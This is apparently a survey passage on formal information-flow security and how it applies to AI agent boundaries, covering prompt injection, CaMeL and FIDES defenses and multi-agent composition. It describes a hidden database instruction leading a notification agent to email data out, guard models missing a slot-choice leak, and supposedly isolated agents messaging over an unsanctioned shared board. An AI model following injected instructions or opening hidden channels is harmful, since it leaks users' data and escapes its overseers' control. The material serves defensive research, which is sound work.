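Encryption poses a different problem because an observer can see an encrypted message without being able to read it. Hutter and Schairer, in *Possibilistic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Encrypted Communication*, extend MAKS with an equivalence relation on visible events that look the same to the observer. If two encrypted messages are equivalent, the observer is allowed to learn that one was sent but not which. They also show how to reduce the resulting proofs to existing unwinding techniques. When choosing the equivalence, the modeller assumes that the encryption is secure rather than proving it.

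*Bounded-Deducibility (BD) Security* builds release into the definition itself. The user specifies a *bound*, which determines what the observer must remain uncertain about, and a *trigger*, after which the restriction no longer applies. In simplified form, a system is secure if the following holds for every run in which the trigger has not occurred:

If a run contains the secrets s and the bound relates s to s′, then some possible run contains s′ and looks the same to the observer.

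Popescu, Bauereiss and Lammich (2021) describe the framework, which applies to nondeterministic systems with inputs and outputs. In this framework, a bound can, for example, let readers learn the final version of a document but nothing about the drafts, and a trigger can lift this restriction for anyone who becomes an author.

The definition of BD Security arose from the requirements of a conference management system. In *CoCon*, Popescu, Lammich and Hou (2021) describe the system, whose confidentiality they verified in Isabelle. Fixed triggers were not flexible enough for a second system, the social-media platform *CoSMed*. Its developers had to make the triggers part of the bounds so that permission to see information could change during a run. Researchers later developed composition results for BD Security and applied them to a distributed version of the platform.

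### Infinite runs

All traces in MAKS are finite. Milushev (2013), in *Reasoning about Hyperproperties*, argues that this makes the framework unsuitable for servers and other systems that are meant to run forever. In one of his examples, the system either alternates h and l forever or prints l three times and stops. A definition that considers only terminating runs accepts this system, because its only terminating run contains no secrets.

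This example is less of a problem for MAKS than it may appear, because prefix closure also includes the beginnings of infinite runs. The trace ⟨h.l.h.l.h.l.h.l⟩ is possible, but no run without h contains four l's, so R fails and MAKS detects the leak.

Finite prefixes cannot express the difference between having produced no visible event yet and never producing one. If the earlier system, with Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩}, always prints l eventually unless h happens first, then permanent silence reveals h. BSD still holds, because ⟨h⟩ looks the same as the unfinished run ⟨⟩. The leak becomes visible if one considers only complete runs, because these include ⟨h⟩ but not ⟨⟩.

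Mantel's definitions do not carry over directly to infinite runs, because an infinite run may have no last confidential event to delete. In Milushev's example, the sequence l₁.h₁.h₂.l₂ repeats forever. A direct translation of D therefore holds trivially, although l₂ always reveals that h₁ and h₂ have happened. Milushev and Dave Clarke rebuilt the predicates and their unwinding conditions using *coinduction*, a method for defining infinite objects and proving things about them step by step. Their version of D can delete any confidential event, not just the last.

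The new version of Mantel's predicate D also differs from the original on finite runs. Consider a system with the complete runs ⟨l₁.h₁.h₂.l₂⟩, ⟨l₁.h₁.l₂⟩ and ⟨l₁.l₂⟩. Mantel's D holds, because we can delete first h₂ and then h₁. The new version fails, because deleting h₁ first gives ⟨l₁.h₂.l₂⟩, which is not one of the system's runs. Milushev accepts this difference because the security properties themselves keep their original meaning on finite systems. He proves coinductive versions of several of Mantel's unwinding theorems and shows how to check such properties with existing model-checking tools.

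### Other frameworks

McLean's interleaving functions combine traces, for example by taking the public events from one and the secret inputs from another. They give a simple way to order properties and study their composition, but they cover only part of what MAKS can express. Zakinthinos and Lee's criterion applies separately to each group of traces with the same public events. It helps decide whether a condition counts as a security property, but it does not break the condition into parts with their own proof methods.

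*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes the subject. A *hyperproperty* is a set of trace sets, so it can express any requirement on a system's set of possible runs, including one on average response time. Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. This decomposition is also a conjunction, but it does not help much with the basic security predicates. They can always be satisfied by adding traces, so they are all liveness hyperproperties, whereas Clarkson and Schneider's verification technique is for safety hyperproperties.

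*A temporal logic of security* (2013) introduced HyperLTL, a logic for writing hyperproperties as formulas that quantify over runs. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) gives this formula for generalized noninterference:

∀π₁. ∀π₂. ∃π₃. □((l_π₁ ↔ l_π₃) ∧ (o_π₁ ↔ o_π₃)) ∧ □(h_π₂ ↔ h_π₃)

Here l stands for public inputs, o for public outputs and h for secret inputs, and □ means "at every step". For any two runs, there must be a third with the public events of the first and the secret inputs of the second.

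Unlike BSD and BSI, the formula lets the third run have different secret outputs from the start, before the secret inputs change. It therefore accepts Pad, because for any h and any public output, some random bit makes them compatible. BSD rejects Pad. HyperLTL can express stricter formulas, but the example shows that two conditions called generalized noninterference can give different results for a real attack. Separating BSD from D makes this difference easy to see.

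HyperLTL has an advantage in automation. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) explains that formulas with only one kind of quantifier are relatively easy to check by running copies of the system side by side. Mixing ∀ and ∃, as generalized noninterference does, makes checking much harder. One approach treats verification as a game in which one player chooses the given runs and the other constructs the required run. Unwinding resembles such a game because osc requires each step to be matched before the next one is known.

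Recent work has also made these logics more useful for design. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) examines a conference system in which an editor decides which articles to accept. Generalized noninterference allows the editor's decisions to be nondeterministic, but it fails if the editor uses secret information to enforce a quota of accepted articles. The first-order method for HyperLTL can detect that a security requirement contradicts a functional one. MAKS has no such check, and although its predicates never contradict each other, they can contradict a requirement that certain things never happen.

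Proof methods have also advanced. Correnson and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness*, show that coinductive relations can approximate a large class of ∀∃ properties, which extends the idea behind unwinding to infinite runs. Gospodinov (2026), in *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)*, presents a logic for proving such properties one part of a program at a time. If [P] C [Q] describes what code C does to the memory it uses, then under certain side conditions a *frame rule* gives [P ⋆ F] C [Q ⋆ F], where F describes separate memory. This makes proofs reusable in larger programs, but it addresses a different problem from Mantel's theorems about components that send each other messages.

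### Are building blocks still an advantage?

HyperLTL formulas can also be joined with "and", so conjunction alone is no longer a reason to choose MAKS. The advantage of MAKS is that each basic security predicate has an unwinding theorem and most have a composition theorem. If a composition fails to preserve a property, the theorems often show which predicate is missing, which is how Mantel found weakened forward correctability. None of the work from 2025 and 2026 discussed here has a comparable set of results for communicating components.

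Conjunction is much less helpful for the limits in this section, because adding a predicate can only make a requirement stricter, whereas releasing information requires an exception to it. The extensions for intransitive policies, encryption and infinite runs therefore all change the predicates or what the observer can distinguish. The old theorems may not apply after such a change. Hutter and Schairer could reuse existing unwinding techniques, but Milushev and Clarke had to prove new versions of the theorems.

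The building blocks are therefore most useful for designing systems from components when the secrets must stay secret and only the order of events matters. For systems that release information under detailed rules, BD Security has stronger practical evidence, because its developers have used it to verify working web applications. For automatic checking of a finite model, HyperLTL has more active tool development. If the main concern is how much an observer learns, as in the 0.99 example, one needs a quantitative definition from the start.

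## Writing the boundary of an AI component as a set of predicates

A boundary specification for an AI component has to cover both what outsiders may learn about the component's private data and how far outside input may influence its actions. In MAKS, one would write a view for each of these and then choose predicates for each view. The closest precedent is a line of work, begun in 2002, on software agents that compare prices for online shoppers.

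### Shopping agents

*Secure Mobile Multiagent Systems In Virtual Marketplaces* (Schaefer, 2002) describes a task in which a customer gives an agent a list of shops, a description of the desired product and an attribute to compare, such as price. The agent finds the shops that have the product and sorts them by that attribute. The agent is a mobile program that travels to a merchant's computer and runs there. This reduces network traffic and lets the agent work while the customer is offline, but the merchant, whose interests differ from the customer's, controls the computer the agent runs on. Several merchants blocked BargainFinder, an early agent that compared CD prices at nine online catalogues.

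Schaefer informally derived security objectives from the participants' interests, and from these the features that the agents and their platforms would need. *Towards Using Possibilistic Information Flow Control to Design Secure Multiagent Systems* (Schairer, 2004) added a formal step by splitting a confidentiality requirement for a whole multi-agent system into requirements for single agents. The resulting theorem covers one class of confidentiality requirements. It assumes that one controls or trusts some of the agents and that the platform behaves reasonably, but it does not depend on how the agents work internally.

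*Security of Multi-Agent Systems* (Hutter, Mantel and colleagues, 2007) uses comparison shopping to present a general method. The method is to restrict information flow between agents and within each agent, verify the agents independently, and derive a guarantee for the whole system from the results.

Such a method has to look beyond the content of messages, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent asks merchant 2 for a price only if merchant 1 has quoted a high one. Let h be the high quote and q the query to merchant 2, so that Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.q⟩}. This is Echo with the message renamed. Merchant 2 learns from the query that merchant 1 is expensive, even if the query never mentions merchant 1. BSD fails for the view ({q}, ∅, {h}). An agent that could query merchant 2 regardless of what merchant 1 had quoted would satisfy BSD.

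Some shopping agents of that period already used machine learning to extract prices from web pages, but their task was narrow. Current AI agents can exchange messages in ordinary language about almost anything. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, considers such free-form protocols essential for agents to generalize across tasks, but warns that they also allow secret collusion and that privacy breaches can spread quickly through a network of agents. A method that derives guarantees for the network from separate checks of its members would therefore be useful.

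### What a boundary is supposed to separate

In AI safety, the word "boundary" also has a more general meaning. Critch (2023) defines boundaries as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. Examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a garden, a national border and a firewall around a local network.

His formal version is an approximate *directed Markov blanket*. It divides the world into an interior, an environment and a boundary between them. The boundary has an active part, which carries influence outward, and a passive part, which carries influence inward. Two quantities measure how well the boundary separates the other two regions:

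- *Infiltration* is the information that the environment's current state gives about the next state of the interior and the active boundary, beyond what the current state of the interior and the boundary already gives.
- *Exfiltration* is the information that the interior's current state gives about the next state of the environment and the passive boundary, beyond what the current state of the environment and the boundary already gives.

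Both are zero if all influence between the interior and the environment passes through the boundary, regardless of what passes through. For example, if an assistant's outgoing email is part of the active boundary, exfiltration can be zero even when the assistant emails a private record to a stranger, because the record leaves through the boundary.

MAKS assumes an interface that nothing can bypass, because its event systems influence each other only through shared events. The basic security predicates restrict what an observer can infer from the events at that interface. A Markov blanket could help to test whether this assumption holds. It fails, for example, if an observer can measure response times but the model has no clock, because some information then bypasses the modelled interface.

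### One view for each direction

The mapping from boundaries to views proposed here is a new construction, not a result from the shopping studies. For outward flow, it uses a confidentiality view like those in earlier sections. V contains what an outsider can see, and C contains the private data.

The same predicates can restrict inward influence when used with an *integrity view*, in which C contains the untrusted inputs and V contains the protected actions. Mantel notes that restrictions on information flow can express integrity as well as confidentiality, and gives an explanation of BSD and BSI that suits both. BSD requires that an event in C never *enable* additional visible behaviour, while BSI requires that it never *disable* visible behaviour that was possible. In an integrity view, the events in C need not be secret and nobody has to observe the events in V. BSD then means that an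 untrusted input never makes a protected action possible, and BSI means that it never blocks one.

Trusted inputs also belong in V, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an assistant makes a payment p either on an instruction u from its user or on a request x from a stranger:

Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨u⟩, ⟨x⟩, ⟨u.p⟩, ⟨x.p⟩}

The stranger's request has the same effect as the user's instruction, so this assistant is open to *prompt injection*, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in untrusted text. BSD still holds if u is in N, because after deleting x from ⟨x.p⟩ we can insert u to get the possible trace ⟨u.p⟩. If u is in V, this insertion is not allowed, and BSD fails because ⟨p⟩ is impossible.

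BSD ignores probabilities, so even with u in V, it would hold if the assistant very occasionally made the payment without any instruction. An integrity view therefore gives useful protection only if the specification rules out protected actions that nobody has requested.

### An assistant and a scheduler

Consider an assistant that has access to its user's private record and works with a separate scheduling agent. An outsider can ask the assistant questions.

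| Event | Meaning | Sender and receiver |
|---|---|---|
| r | an entry from the private record | record to assistant |
| x | a question | outsider to assistant |
| a | a reply | assistant to outsider |
| m | a message about the schedule | assistant to scheduler |
| k | a message in return | scheduler to assistant |
| d | the notice "done" | assistant to scheduler, also seen by the outsider |
| b | a booking | scheduler to calendar |

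The assistant accepts r, x and k at any time and can send m at any time. It can send one reply per question. It can send d once, but if it has received any r or k, it must send an m between the latest of these and d.

The scheduler accepts m at any time and can send k at any time. It can make one booking per m. It accepts d once, but if it has received any m, it must send a k after the latest m before it accepts d. So each agent has to send an update about anything new before it can take part in the notice.

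The boundary specification consists of two views of the whole system, with BSD and BSI required for both. To prove it from the components, one also needs views for each agent:

| View | V | N | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, whole system | x, a, d | m, k, b | r |
| Confidentiality, assistant | x, a, d | m | r, k |
| Confidentiality, scheduler | d | k, b | m |
| Integrity, whole system | r, m, k, d, b | a | x |
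| Integrity, assistant | r, m, k, d | a | x |
| Integrity, scheduler | m, k, d, b | – | – |

**Integrity.** For the whole system, BSD means that a question from the outsider never enables a message between the agents, a notice or a booking, and BSI means that it never prevents one. Only the assistant needs a proof, because the scheduler has no events in C. Questions affect only the replies, which are in N, so deleting a question requires at most deleting a reply to it. Since m and k are both in V, the agents have no hidden messages to use in corrections. The composition is therefore well-behaved, and both predicates hold for the whole system.

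This specification prevents the outsider from requesting a meeting, so it rules out intended behavior if a question is supposed to lead to a booking. To allow such a request, the assistant can show it to its user and send m only after the user's instruction u, where u is in V. BSD then holds as long as the user could have given the same instruction unprompted. BSD does not cover whether the request persuaded the user, because that influence takes place outside the system.

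For confidentiality, BSD here means that an observer cannot deduce from any combination of replies and notices that a private entry has arrived, and BSI means that the observer cannot deduce that one has not arrived. Together, the two predicates also hide which private entry arrived.

Each agent satisfies both predicates by itself. In the assistant, deleting r or k never blocks the notice, and after inserting either before the notice, one can add an m. In the scheduler, deleting an m may leave an extra booking, which one can delete because b is in N. After inserting an m before the notice, one can add a k.

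The combined system satisfies BSD but fails BSI. The trace ⟨d⟩ is possible, but if we insert r before d, the assistant must send m before the notice. The scheduler must then send k, the assistant must send another m, and so on without end. The notice can therefore occur only if the agents have exchanged no messages and no entry has arrived. An outsider who sees "done" knows that the assistant has not yet received anything from the private record.

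Ordinary testing would probably expose this fault, because the notice never appears once the agents have started communicating. Other leaks with the same cause, such as the one in McCullough's example, are harder to spot.

Because corrections use m in one direction and k in the other, and the agents share the visible event d, the composition conditions require more than BSD and BSI. At least one agent must also satisfy a forward-correctable predicate at d.

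### Four repairs and what they cost

| Design | Requirement for the agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages go only from the assistant to the scheduler | BSD and BSI | The assistant receives no answers. |
| The agents share no visible event | BSD and BSI | The outsider may see "done" before the scheduler has finished. |
| Messages between the agents are confidential | BSD and BSI for a stricter view | The notice cannot depend on the agents' work. |
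| One agent satisfies a stronger predicate | BSD and BSI, plus FCI at d for one agent | That agent must take part in the notice without responding to the latest message. |

**One-way messages.** Suppose the scheduler records k in a log instead of sending it to the assistant. After r, the system can perform ⟨r.m.k.d⟩, since the assistant does not receive k and has nothing new to pass on. BSD and BSI now suffice, even though the agents still share the notice. But without messages from the scheduler, the assistant cannot find out whether a slot was free or propose another one.

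A mailbox that holds k and delivers it to the assistant later avoids most of this problem. It plays the same role as the delay component D between Q and P, so by the network theorem the whole system satisfies BSD and BSI. Neither agent needs new rules, except that the assistant must receive its messages from the mailbox. The remaining problem is that the assistant may send the notice while an answer is still waiting.

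In this version, the assistant and the scheduler share no visible event. The assistant sends "done" only to the outsider and tells the scheduler separately, through a hidden message e. The agents no longer have to agree on when the public notice happens. After r, the assistant can send m and then the notice, and the scheduler can answer later.

For the theorem to apply, the scheduler must accept e at any time, so it can no longer delay finishing until it has answered the latest message. If the shared notice was meant to confirm to everyone that both agents had finished, it no longer does so in this design. The loss is small if the outsider only needs to know that the assistant has finished.

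Moving the messages m and k from N to C in every confidentiality view prevents either agent from correcting a trace by changing a message to the other. This removes the problem of hidden corrections, so the composition is well-behaved whatever the agents do.

However, the individual requirements become much stricter, because the outsider must not be able to infer even that the agents have communicated. The assistant violates BSD, because deleting m from ⟨r.m.d⟩ gives the impossible trace ⟨r.d⟩, and no events are available to correct it. To satisfy the new view, the assistant would have to be able to send "done" whether or not it had told the scheduler anything. For instance, it could send the notice at a fixed time of day, but not in response to finishing the work. This solution suits few systems other than those in which the existence of the communication is secret.

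If the outsider can watch the network between the agents, m and k cannot be in C. Hutter and Schairer's extension for encrypted communication suits this situation, since the notice could then depend on the exchange of messages while their content stayed secret. The designer would have to check whether the composition theorems still apply to the extended predicates.

The last design keeps both directions of communication and the shared notice, but assumes that the assistant satisfies a stronger predicate, FCI, with ∇ = {d}, Υ = {k} and Δ = ∅. Whenever the assistant can send the notice, it must also be able to receive k and send the notice immediately afterwards.

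The original assistant fails this test because ⟨d⟩ is possible but ⟨k.d⟩ is not. It passes if we require an update only after r and not after k. The combined system can then perform ⟨r.m.k.d⟩, where the exchange ends with a message from the scheduler instead of continuing forever. The scheduler needs no change, and we only have to prove FCI for it in the trivial case where ∇ is empty.

Alternatively, we could leave the assistant unchanged and let the scheduler accept the notice directly after an unanswered m. Weakened forward correctability places the requirement on the scheduler, because the notice is one of its inputs. Either choice works for a single pair, but when different teams separately build a large collection of agents, they should all use the same version.

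The extra proof is small here because the condition concerns only one visible event, but it would grow if the agents shared many kinds of public notice. For this pair, the stronger predicate seems the best choice if someone can change one agent's rules. If both agents come from suppliers who will not change them, the mailbox is more practical.

### What a choice of predicates adds

A single demand for noninterference forbids an input from having any effect on the protected side. Some boundaries need to forbid only one kind of effect. Suppose an outsider should be able to cancel a future booking but never to cause one. Let x now be a cancellation:

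Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨x⟩, ⟨b⟩, ⟨b.x⟩}

For the integrity view ({b}, ∅, {x}), BSD holds because every booking is also possible without the outsider, but BSI fails because no booking is possible after a cancellation. Requiring BSD alone therefore lets the outsider veto bookings but not initiate anything. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference would rule out the veto as well.

The opposite combination, BSI without BSD, suits an alarm. Anyone may report a fire and thereby trigger a shutdown, but no message from outside may prevent a shutdown that was otherwise possible. The composition theorem for BSI, however, also requires both components to satisfy BSD. A designer who wants only the alarm property may therefore have to check it on the whole system.

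The separate predicates also make a failed proof more informative. In the assistant example, testing the whole system for noninterference would show only that something leaks, whereas the missing FCI condition points to a specific change in one agent's rules.

### What the predicates leave out

An agent that can do anything at any time satisfies all fourteen predicates for every view, because no trace is ever missing. Such an agent can send passwords to strangers or delete the user's files. If it can send every possible password regardless of which one is real, an outsider who sees one cannot rule out any password as the real one. This result is sensible for a secure communication channel, but nobody would accept the predicates as a complete boundary for an AI agent.

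The specification therefore also needs ordinary prohibitions, such as "never delete the user's files". A prohibition removes traces, so one has to check BSD and BSI again after adding it.

Views can only partly express whether a flow of information is appropriate. A patient may want an assistant to mention an illness to a clinic but not to an employer, and separate views for the clinic and the employer can express this. They cannot express that the clinic may use the information to arrange treatment but not to sell insurance, because both uses begin with the same message and the later use may happen outside the system.

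Consent is similarly hard to express. In Critch's account, a boundary can be crossed without being violated, as when two single-celled organisms both open their membranes to exchange DNA. A view cannot express this because it assigns an event to C for the whole run. If the user's consent is an event in the model, an extension with release conditions can lift the restriction after that event. To write the condition, someone still has to decide what the user has consented to, for how long and for what purpose.

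## Whether AI components meet the framework's assumptions

The rules given for the assistant and the scheduler determined all their possible traces. A real assistant would probably run on a language model, which writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random using probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Its developers train it on examples and never write down which replies it can give. To apply MAKS, one would have to find the model's traces in some other way, and even a list of its possible replies might be of little use in judging security.

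### Testing without a specification

Without a specification, a tester can run the system with and without the secret and compare the results. *AgentTell* (2026) describes such a test for agents that operate a web browser. In a "loaded" run, the agent reads a secret on one page and then does a second task on another page. In a "cold" run, it does only the second task. The test repeats this with every candidate secret, because an agent may tend to choose an option that happens to match one of them.

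Deleting a confidential event from a real system's run and sampling new runs mirrors the deletion in BSD, but it can't decide whether BSD holds. Finding a matching run without the event confirms BSD only in that one case. If a thousand attempts produce no match, a matching run may still exist but be rare. Sampling can therefore neither prove nor refute BSD for a system that behaves randomly.

A deterministic system is easier to test, because a single run without the secret shows everything that can happen without it. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) makes this distinction for a related form of noninterference. Two runs can demonstrate a violation on a deterministic server, but on a server that behaves randomly, one has to compare frequencies and check them against a "floor", which is how often the outcome changes when one repeats a run unchanged.

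*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In the paper's example, the assistant offers slot 10 if a busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in either case, so each offer looks harmless on its own. Nine language models, acting as guards, judged the assistant's actions one at a time. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials. When the same models saw the runs for both cases together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials and one flagged it in 17.

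Even so, a suspicious pair of runs does not prove that a random agent leaks. An assistant that picks any free slot at random reveals nothing, but two of its runs can differ in this way. The right requirement is that the probabilities of the agent's offers do not depend on the hidden reason. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can decide this for all agents, because a leaking agent can behave almost exactly like a secure one.

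Sampling can give an upper bound on how often a leak occurs. No leak occurred in 80 test episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts the rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. However, a leak that occurs in 2% of episodes would have a 20% chance of not appearing in 80 episodes, and the bound applies only to the situations tested.

Their first analysis of this experiment reported a leak, but the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions, and the analysis had picked up a difference in the wording. They dismissed the result because their policy concerns the slots and not the wording. But a recipient reads the whole message, so under a view in which V contains the full text, a systematic difference in wording would count as a leak.

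### When almost every reply is possible

The wording of a text can reveal information that the text never states. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story. A second model then had to pick which of two stories went with a given secret word. For stories by Llama 4, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When given stricter instructions to avoid anything related to the word, most models wrote stories that were conspicuously unrelated to it, which was also detectable.

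The basic security predicates would not detect these leaks if the model can choose any token at every step. A language model gives each token i a score zᵢ and normally turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T > 0 is a setting called the temperature. The exponential function is always positive, so every token has some probability, and so does every finite reply within the length limit. Let the tokens of the reply be visible and the secret word confidential. Deleting the secret may make a story far less likely but never impossible, so BSD holds. If the model accepts secrets at any time, so does BSI. This is the 0.99 example again, except that here the predicates hold because of how the system generates text, whatever it has learned.

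Whether a model satisfies BSD also depends on sampling settings that have little to do with security. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so each input has one reply, and BSD fails if the secret changes even one word of it. Many samplers discard improbable tokens, which puts them between this case and sampling from every token. The same model can therefore fail BSD with one sampler and satisfy it with another, even if it leaks with both.

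### Ignoring improbable traces

One could try to repair the predicates by counting a trace as possible only if its probability reaches some threshold ε. The following argument is new, not a published result.

The component doesn't assign probabilities to inputs, because they come from outside. Let the weight w(τ) of a trace τ be the product of the probabilities of the component's own events in τ, each conditioned on the events before it. The traces with w(τ) ≥ ε, for a chosen threshold ε, form a prefix-closed set, because removing the last event of a trace never lowers its weight. This set is an ordinary event system, and every MAKS theorem applies to it.

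The difficulty arises when we combine components. If they make their random choices independently, and we ignore how their events interleave, the weight of a trace of the whole system is the product of the weights of its projections. Suppose we have two unconnected copies of Murmur, one with events h₁ and l₁ and the other with h₂ and l₂. Each prints its message with probability 1 after its secret instruction and with probability 0.1 otherwise. We set ε = 0.05.

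Each copy satisfies BSD because its message without the instruction has weight 0.1, which counts as possible. In the combined system, ⟨h₁.l₁.l₂⟩ also has weight 0.1 and is possible. Deleting h₁ leaves ⟨l₁.l₂⟩, whose weight of 0.01 is too low to count as possible. BSD therefore fails even for a product, the kind of composition least likely to break a property.

The composition proofs still give a weaker result. Let T₁ and T₂ be the sets of component traces with weight at least ε, and suppose they meet the conditions of the BSD theorem. Every trace of the whole system with weight at least ε lies in T₁ ∥ T₂, because neither component's weight can be smaller than their product. The theorem implies that the corrected trace also lies in T₁ ∥ T₂, so its weight is at least ε². With n components, the bound becomes εⁿ. For ten agents and ε = 0.05, this is about 10⁻¹³, which gives no practical protection.

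A threshold for whole traces also excludes most ordinary text. If each token has probability 0.5, a five-token reply falls below a threshold of 0.05. Applying the threshold to each step instead would make the trace sets compose exactly, because joining components does not change the probability of a single step. But a reply of 20 tokens with probability 0.05 each would still count as possible, even though its probability is about 10⁻²⁶, so the original problem returns.

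Both versions can also miss large differences in probability and report tiny ones as leaks. If a reply has probability 0.6 with the secret and 0.4 without it, any threshold up to 0.4 misses the difference. If the probabilities are 0.051 and 0.049, a threshold of 0.05 reports a leak even though they differ by only 0.002.

Comparing the probabilities directly avoids these problems. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) do this in their *LLMbda* calculus, a small programming language for reasoning about agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculus uses a form of noninterference in which inputs that look the same to an observer must lead to compatible probabilities for what the observer sees, apart from differences in whether the program terminates.

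### Events missing from the model

The composition theorems assume that components affect each other only through the shared events the designer has declared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how supposedly isolated AI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board. If a designer models two agents as a product but omits a file they can both write to, the proof does not apply to the running system.

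Any program may have a channel that its designer overlooked, but a conventional component usually uses only the channels it was programmed to use. An agent with general-purpose tools can find new ones while working on a task, so the designer has to enforce the list of events from outside the agent, for example by blocking all other network and file access.

Sorting the declared events into V, N and C is also harder. *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that a model receives trusted and untrusted text as a single sequence, even if the application describes them as separate, so its next token can depend on both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats choosing which parts of a model's context to label separately as an open challenge. It also suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with "soft" ones that record how much information an output carries about each source.

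### Controlling information around the model

Several systems avoid these questions by controlling what goes into and comes out of the model. CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, divides the work between two language models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and it writes a Python program that carries out the task. The *quarantined* model processes untrusted data, such as emails, but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

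Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *control-flow integrity*. Trusted information alone determines the plan, including all its branches. Untrusted data may decide which branch the program takes but cannot add a new one. According to Schroeder de Witt, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with comparable task performance.

The implementation's interpreter can miss a dependency when untrusted data determines which branch assigns a value, and retrying after a failed policy check can also leak information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as dynamic typing make strong information-flow guarantees difficult.

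*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels each piece of data by who may read it and whether it is trusted. Anything the model produces inherits the most restrictive labels of its input. To keep one untrusted email from restricting everything that follows, FIDES hides the email in a variable, which the planning model can pass on without reading. A second model can answer questions about the hidden text in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer, for example, gives the planner at most one bit.

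The confidentiality guarantee is *explicit secrecy*, which forbids secret data from flowing directly into public outputs but permits leaks through the choice of actions. The shopping agent whose query to merchant 2 revealed merchant 1's high quote can satisfy explicit secrecy, because the query need not contain the quote. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because, they argue, noninterference would essentially forbid public actions after any access to secret data. Their proof also assumes a deterministic language model and leaves out timing.

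They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the attacks they judged successful after manual review, and the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the benchmark's four environments.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

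The policy checks stop the attacks but make the agent less useful. Hiding data in variables recovers a small part of the lost usefulness, and better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1 and no policy checks, FIDES was only 6.3% behind the basic agent.

Later systems address particular weaknesses of this approach:

- *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic to CaMeL, so that one can verify a plan before running it.
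- *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control to agents that keep their memory from one request to the next.
- *APPA* (2026) lets an agent read untrusted data in a temporary copy of itself, which can return only results of a restricted shape.
- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds the restrictions into the types of a programming language. A subagent may then use tools even after reading untrusted data, as long as the labels permit it.
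- *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) introduces FlowSeal, which uses three levels of labels and states its guarantee for the execution traces of a single agent.

### Joining protected agents

CaMeL and FIDES provide guarantees for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee no longer holds when one agent calls another. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The orchestrator gets the data from a database agent and passes the summary to a notification agent. All three use CaMeL. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

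The first two agents keep the hidden instruction away from their privileged models. But the orchestrator inserts the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The notification agent's privileged model reads the hidden instruction and adds the email to its plan.

They also prove that if agents can pass the result of one tool on to another, then every tree of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity for some user request.

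In MAKS terms, the agents' views are not properly separated. In an integrity view, the orchestrator's message belongs in N for the sender, since it may change with untrusted data. The receiver treats the message as trusted, so it is in V for the receiver. Proper separation instead requires it to be in C for the receiver.

Their solution, *multi-CaMeL*, does almost exactly this. Each request has one channel for trusted instructions and another for data, which the receiver's privileged model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

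Five language models were each tested on 949 attack cases. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Almost all the successful attacks were against two older models, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. The benchmark is therefore more informative about the older models than about the newest. The attacks were also not designed to defeat multi-CaMeL.

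On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most of the failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

The argument for multi-CaMeL covers only trees, in which each agent has one parent and communicates through calls and replies. It does not cover agents that communicate as equals, share memory or send messages in a loop, where Mantel's theorems would be most useful. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reports other work on flows between agents, such as SafeFlow, which passes risk labels along a graph of tasks, messages and agent states. The survey leaves open how restrictions can stay effective as a workflow changes.

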